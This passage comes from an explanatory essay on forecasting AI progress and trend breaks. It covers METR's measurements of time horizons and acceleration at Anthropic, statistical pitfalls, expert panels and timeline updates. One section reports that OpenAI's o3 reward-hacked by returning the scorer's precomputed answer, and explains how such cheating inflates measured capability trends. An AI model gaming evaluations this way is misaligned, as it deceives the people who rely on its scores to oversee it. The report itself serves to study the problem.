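where $H$ is the horizon, $t_1$ the date at which it becomes infinite, and $A$ and $q$ are constants. With $q = 1$ this is the hyperbola of earlier sections, and a higher $q$ makes the final rise steeper. The error for $q = 1$ was a third of the error for an exponential, and it shrank further as $q$ rose. For values of $q$ from 1 to 3, which the author considered plausible, $t_1$ fell between late 2025 and 15 November 2026.

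A commenter called gjm looked at the code and found that the author had fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, but the exponential by minimising errors in their logarithms. The author had then compared both curves by their errors in the horizons, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to reduce.

The difference is large because horizons span a wide range. An error of 20 percent is 0.4 minutes for a model with a horizon of 2 minutes and 24 minutes for one with a horizon of two hours. After squaring, the second error counts 3,600 times as much as the first. A curve fitted to the logarithms treats the two errors as equal, so it can miss the latest models by more and still describe the whole series better.

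When gjm fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential had a lower total error (0.107) than the hyperbola with $q = 2$ (0.141). The author checked the result, agreed and put a correction at the top of the post. This removes the evidence for a hyperbola but doesn't establish that growth was exponential. Over such a short series, a curve that gradually speeds up and one that is about to level off can fit almost equally well.

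The dates have since provided a further test. The last was 15 November, and five days later METR published an update in which some capabilities were still on an exponential path.

### A break inside one company

The newest evidence of a break comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which also drew on interviews and other internal data, was about a factor of two, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

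The philosopher Toby Ord read the same scores as mostly a one-time jump. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord pointed out that the model Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings such a jump. After allowing for it, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A year of data can fit both a large increase in a trend's yearly rate and a one-time jump with a smaller increase. An index that used to rise by 10 points a year would gain 20 in the next year if its rate doubled, but also if it jumped by 6 points and then rose at 14 a year.

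| Years after the change | Rate doubles | Jump of 6 points, then 1.4 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +20 |
| 2 | +40 | +34 |
| 3 | +60 | +48 |

Later models can distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress, and METR had seen three that the public had not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but that the internal models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which is evidence against a pure jump. Ord's mixture of the two also predicts that later models will keep gaining at a somewhat higher rate, so it will take longer to reject.

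METR repeated the analysis using different statistical methods and benchmarks, and leaving out certain models. Almost every version showed a speed-up of about a factor of two. METR also warned, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This would make the speed-up look larger, because it is measured relative to those years. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year but rose by only 8 in those years, a later rise of 15.2 points is 1.9 times the recent rate but about 1.5 times the normal one.

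Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. According to Rodriguez, the removed evidence led METR to take the factor of two more seriously.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, and METR suggested that Anthropic might partly have been catching up. This fits Epoch's index, where the best score from any company has risen at a steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no visible change in October 2025. One company can double its pace without changing the frontier's rate, at least until it is far enough ahead to set the frontier by itself.

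### Progress on work that is hard to grade

In November 2026 METR also updated its public tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

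The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can grade and its performance on the work people want done is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would imply if extended. Four months is a short test, since METR's trend implies only about one doubling in that time. Still, a break in the trend on computer-graded tasks doesn't have to appear in the work people want done.

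### False breaks

A series can also bend because of how people measure it. Like the MMLU scores in Pedersen's data, most benchmark scores have to flatten as they near 100 percent, and they often start flat as well. If models' odds of solving a problem grew by a factor of about 2.7 every year, their scores in successive years might be 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. The yearly gains are 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress on the chart seems to speed up and then slow down, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout. Plotting the odds on a log axis would give a straight line.

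Time-horizon estimates become unreliable as models approach the limit of the task set used to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. By February 2026 models could do nearly all the tasks. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to almost 11 months of progress at a doubling every 89 days. A difference of a few tasks could make the newest point look like a jump or a slowdown.

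*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task models can do without first writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would be years early. But Astra solved nearly all their tasks, so they could only bound its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Even 8 minutes is ahead of their prediction, so there was probably a real jump, but its size is uncertain.

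Changing the tasks can also change the slope. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4. If a model released two years later had a horizon of 300 minutes on both task sets, the doubling time between the two models would shrink from 144 to 117 days solely because the starting estimate was lower. METR recalculated its estimates for GPT-4 and later models, so the new series is internally consistent from March 2023. Extending it backwards with the old values for earlier models could create a false break, as with the two versions of the Census question.

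Models can also raise their scores by cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when told to make a program faster, found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks and in less than 1 percent of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks.

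Even a little cheating can lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's earlier data how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The decline is slow enough that if cheating raises a model's success rate from 50 to 55 percent on tasks of a given length, its 50 percent horizon grows by about half. If horizons double every 89 days, that is nearly two months of apparent progress. If models cheat equally often year after year, their scores are too high but the measured growth rate stays the same. The growth rate changes when cheating becomes more common from one generation of models to the next, or when testers get better at catching it.

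## How forecasters deal with trends that may break

A company choosing where to build a data centre needs a forecast before a statistical test can settle whether a trend has broken. It also needs some idea of how far off the forecast may be. Forecasters usually start by extending the past trend and checking how far such forecasts have tended to miss for other technologies.

### Extending the trend, with error bars

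Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. They used hindcasting, which means choosing a date in the past, forecasting later costs from the data up to that date, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Because each forecast used only the five latest yearly changes, they could make more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

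Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change (the drift), and $n_t$ is that year's random shock. Every shock is permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 10 percent more expensive this year, the expected cost in every later year also rises by 10 percent. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the logged data assumes instead that the price will return to the line. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than the straight line, especially for the next few years.

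If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of the error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The $\tau$ in the bracket comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from the error in the estimated drift, which grows with every year the forecaster extends it. For a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 10 with five years of data and 6.25 with 20, so the typical error is 3.2 or 2.5 yearly standard deviations. If the forecaster also has to estimate $K$ from the same data, these figures rise to about 4.5 and 2.6.

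In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor fell by about 40 percent a year, with a $K$ of 0.24. The central forecast is that transistors will be 12 times cheaper in five years. If $K$ is treated as known, the range within one standard deviation of that forecast is 6 to 26 times cheaper when it is based on five years of data, and 7 to 22 times cheaper when it is based on 20.

The real errors were larger than this simple formula implies, because shocks in consecutive years tended to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this when they forecast the cost of solar panels, and gave a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction, their formulas would have given a chance of about 1 percent.

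Some of the 53 series contain clear breaks. The model doesn't account for them, but the measured errors include their effects, and the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is good evidence that extending a trend works for ordinary technologies. It probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, though, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved over their whole record, possibly including some whose progress stopped early. They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks, which is a reason to give fast AI trends wide error bars.

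### Forecasting from production

A forecaster can also tie cost to how much people make. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes got cheaper by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Wright's law is

$$C = C_1 Q^{-b}$$

where $Q$ is cumulative production, $C_1$ the cost of the first unit and $b$ the speed of learning. If cumulative production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially too, and Wright's law makes the same forecast as Moore's.

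Forecasts that extend the trend in cost over time differ from those based on Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent, and cumulative production has doubled every two years. If it starts to double every year, a chart of cost against time shows a trend break, while a chart of cost against cumulative production stays straight. Wright's law explains the break, but using it to predict the break requires a forecast of production, which is itself a forecast of how people respond.

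Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013 and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, according to *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so switching between them gives little protection against a break in the trend.

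### How much of the past to use

The error formula gives a smaller error for a longer window, because more data give a steadier estimate of the drift. But it assumes that the drift never changed. After a break, most of the data in a long window come from before the break, so the estimate mostly reflects the old drift.

If the drift changed two years ago, a 20-year window contains 18 years of the old rate, a five-year window contains three, and a two-year window contains none. The table gives the typical error of a five-year forecast, in yearly standard deviations, when $K$ is known. The size of the break is the change in drift, also in yearly standard deviations.

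| Size of the break | 2-year window | 5-year window | 20-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

The long window is best if the break is small, and the shortest if it is large. The forecaster has to choose a window before she knows how large the break is, and she can't learn much about that from two years of data.

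When Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years of past data, the forecast errors kept falling as the window grew. So for a typical technology, it helps to use a long history. This average result is less helpful to someone who has specific reasons to suspect a break, such as a new method of training AI systems.

### Hedging against a break

One remedy is to average forecasts based on different lengths of past data, or windows, instead of choosing one window. The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann examined such averages in 2007 and showed that including some data from before a break can improve a forecast. For example, suppose a technology improved by half a doubling a year until two years ago and by one doubling a year since. Ignoring noise, a 20-year window forecasts 6.7-fold growth over the next five years, a five-year window 11-fold and a two-year window 32-fold.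 Averaging the three growth rates gives 13-fold, which is much too low if the fast rate lasts and about double the actual growth if the old rate returns. The average is never further off than the worst window, though at least one window will usually be more accurate.

Another remedy is to adjust the forecast to start from the latest value. Michael Clements and David Hendry found that economic forecasts often fail because the level of a series shifts unexpectedly, and that forecasters can correct much of the resulting error by carrying the latest error forward. Suppose a fitted trend gives 100 for this year and 120 for next year, but this year's value turns out to be 150, or 50% higher than forecast. Raising next year's forecast by the same percentage gives 180.

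Shifting a forecast to close its latest gap with the data works well after a jump. After a change of slope, the shift removes the gap that has built up so far, but a new one starts to open at once. A random walk makes this correction automatically because its forecasts start from the latest value. However, that value may be a fluke. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that a forecaster who started from it might carry a large measurement error into every later year. Correcting by half the gap is a reasonable compromise when the data are that noisy.

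Both remedies deal with breaks that have already happened. To allow for future ones, a forecaster can assign a yearly probability to a break. Hennessy and Patterson's figures for single processors contain three changes of growth rate in 32 years, or about one a decade. At 10 percent a year, the chance of five years without a break is 59 percent. How much a break matters depends on when it comes. A quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years. If it starts quadrupling every year after the first year, it grows 512-fold, but if that change comes after the fourth year, it grows only 64-fold.

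### What a median hides

A forecaster who allows for breaks in a trend forecasts a mixture of possible futures. Suppose an ability has doubled every six months, and she considers three possibilities for the next two years.

| Future | Probability | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 25% | 12 months | 4-fold |
| Trend continues | 50% | 6 months | 16-fold |
| Faster | 25% | 3 months | 256-fold |

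Her median is 16-fold growth, the same as if she were certain the trend would continue. If a safeguard fails once the ability has grown 100-fold, she thinks there is a 25 percent chance it will fail within two years, but her median doesn't show this risk.

A small change in a forecaster's beliefs can also cause a large change in her median. If new evidence raises the probability of the faster future from 25 to 49 percent, her median stays at 16-fold. Another two points would raise it to 256-fold. In a real forecast, each future has its own spread, so the median moves less abruptly, but it can still jump after a small change in beliefs.

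A panel's median also hides disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on earlier questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest from disagreement between experts. Evidence that persuades one camp could therefore move the panel's median sharply even if most members don't change their minds.

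### How the panel has done

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's 80 percent time horizon would be at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

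The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend since 2019. At the four-month pace that recent data suggested, the horizon would reach about 6 hours by December. So the experts forecast as if from a long window of data. They expected progress to slow sharply in later years, since the median expert gave 2030 as the date by which the horizon had an even chance of reaching 8 hours. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes only 2.4 doublings, which implies at least 18 months per doubling.

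The panel's forecasts had been further off the winter before. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five, and that earlier models had together solved three. The experts were clearly too cautious, but on such a small test a few lucky answers can raise the score as much as they expected it to rise over several years.

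Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the panel, reviewed its forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He gives an even higher LiveCodeBench Pro score for the end of 2025, 53 percent. He had predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he had expected 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but the best score reached 94 percent in September 2026.

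His main explanation is the window dilemma. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so averaging led him to predict too little progress. That doesn't prove he was wrong to average, since the same forecasts would have looked wise if progress had slipped back. The panel's many misses are also less independent than they look, because a single faster trend could have caused most of them.

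Forecasts of the economy had a more mixed record. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But he also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters can underestimate how fast the technology will advance and still be right about how the economy will respond, which is a good reason to forecast the two separately.

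### A date that moved three times in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts every few months, so readers can easily see how they change. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

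They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, citing METR's revised tests and new models that had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. His forecast of mid-2028 depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon would need more than ten doublings to go from 1.5 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours, and would not get there until late 2029.

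The group knew how much rested on that assumption. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, which use AI companies' revenue and the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. For the programmers, they extend the growth of the extra speed, so a factor of 2 counts as 1. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The date is very sensitive to the current value:

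| Current speed of programmers with AI | Where the figure comes from | Doublings of the extra speed needed | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | spring 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |

All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, but acknowledged that they might still have leaned towards their existing views.

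In its November report on Anthropic, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up it had found at the company. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a stronger milestone would be reached in 2027, with AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Lifland's earlier median forecast for that milestone was about 2030.

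That is a large shift to base on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report left out too much. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thought some people were overreacting and others were catching up on changes they should have made months earlier.

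His complaint about late changes follows from the rule that a forecaster who expects next quarter's evidence to bring her predicted date forward should bring it forward today. Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction therefore suggest that the forecaster is underreacting to evidence, though three moves in a year are too few to prove it.

Since August the group has also said that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow development, later milestones would not show that the model was wrong.

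### Reasons for later dates

Some forecasts moved later while the measured trends sped up. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for the first general AI system went from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 roughly a year later. To count, the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things, so faster progress in coding doesn't bring the date forward much if robotics is the slowest part.

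A forecast date can also move later just because time passes. If a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening each year, her median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later for every year the event doesn't happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a later date still. To count as general AI under its definition, a system must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median chance of this happening by 2050 was 50 percent. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050.

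Toby Ord expects progress to slow because repeating the recent gains would take far more computing power. Companies have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. At first this used a small part of the computing power for training, so they could expand it cheaply. If it uses 1 unit out of 100, making it ten times larger raises the total to 109. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 199, and a third raises it to 1,099. If each step improves the model by a similar amount, progress must slow when companies can no longer afford the next step. The argument is sound for any one method, but companies may find a cheaper one. Through September 2026, Epoch's index showed no slowdown.

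Naam's doubts about computer-graded tests are also a reason to expect later dates. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. METR's report was about Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

### Forecasting the response

A forecaster of laws or public opinion rarely has a smooth trend to extend, but she can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in the US Congress become law. The European Union's data protection regulation took more than four years from proposal to adoption, and its AI Act took about three. Someone who expects a major AI law to pass within a year of its proposal needs a reason to think this one will move faster.

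A shock can be a good reason to expect a trend to break. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. Because governments tend to wait and then act suddenly, forecasters do better to combine separate rates for ordinary years and years with a shock than to use one average rate. Suppose the chance of a strict AI law is 5 percent in a quiet year and 50 percent in a year with a serious accident, and that one year in five has such an accident. The overall chance is 14 percent, but after an accident the forecaster should move straight to 50 percent.

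A forecaster estimating adoption takes base rates from earlier technologies, and the result depends on which ones she picks. Electric motors took decades to spread through factories, while ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in two years. She should give more weight to ChatGPT when forecasting how many people will try a product, and to electric motors when forecasting how firms will reorganise.

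Public reaction is even harder to forecast. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it found that progress had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase, but the group thought people were plainly paying more attention to AI and wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure.

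Wording caused a similar problem for the panel, because a forecaster could correctly predict that governments would step in and still get a question wrong. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

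Conditional forecasts estimate how society would respond to different rates of technological progress. The institute asked experts how much money cybercrime would take if AI progressed slowly and if it progressed rapidly. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion in the slow case and $70 billion in the rapid one. Readers who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still use both figures. Similarly, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to society if AI research accelerated by various amounts.

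Conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, are hard to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose one year in four is dangerous, and governments restrict AI in 80 percent of dangerous years and 10 percent of safe ones. A restriction halves the risk of a disaster, from 20 to 10 percent in a dangerous year and from 1 to 0.5 percent in a safe one. An accurate forecast would still put the risk at about 7 percent in years with a restriction and about 2 percent in years without one, because most restrictions happen in dangerous years.

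| | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| If governments restrict AI | 7.4% |
| If they don't | 2.3% |

Both figures are correct, but a minister who read them as advice would reject a measure that halves the risk. To learn how a restriction affects risk, a forecaster has to compare years that were equally dangerous before governments acted.
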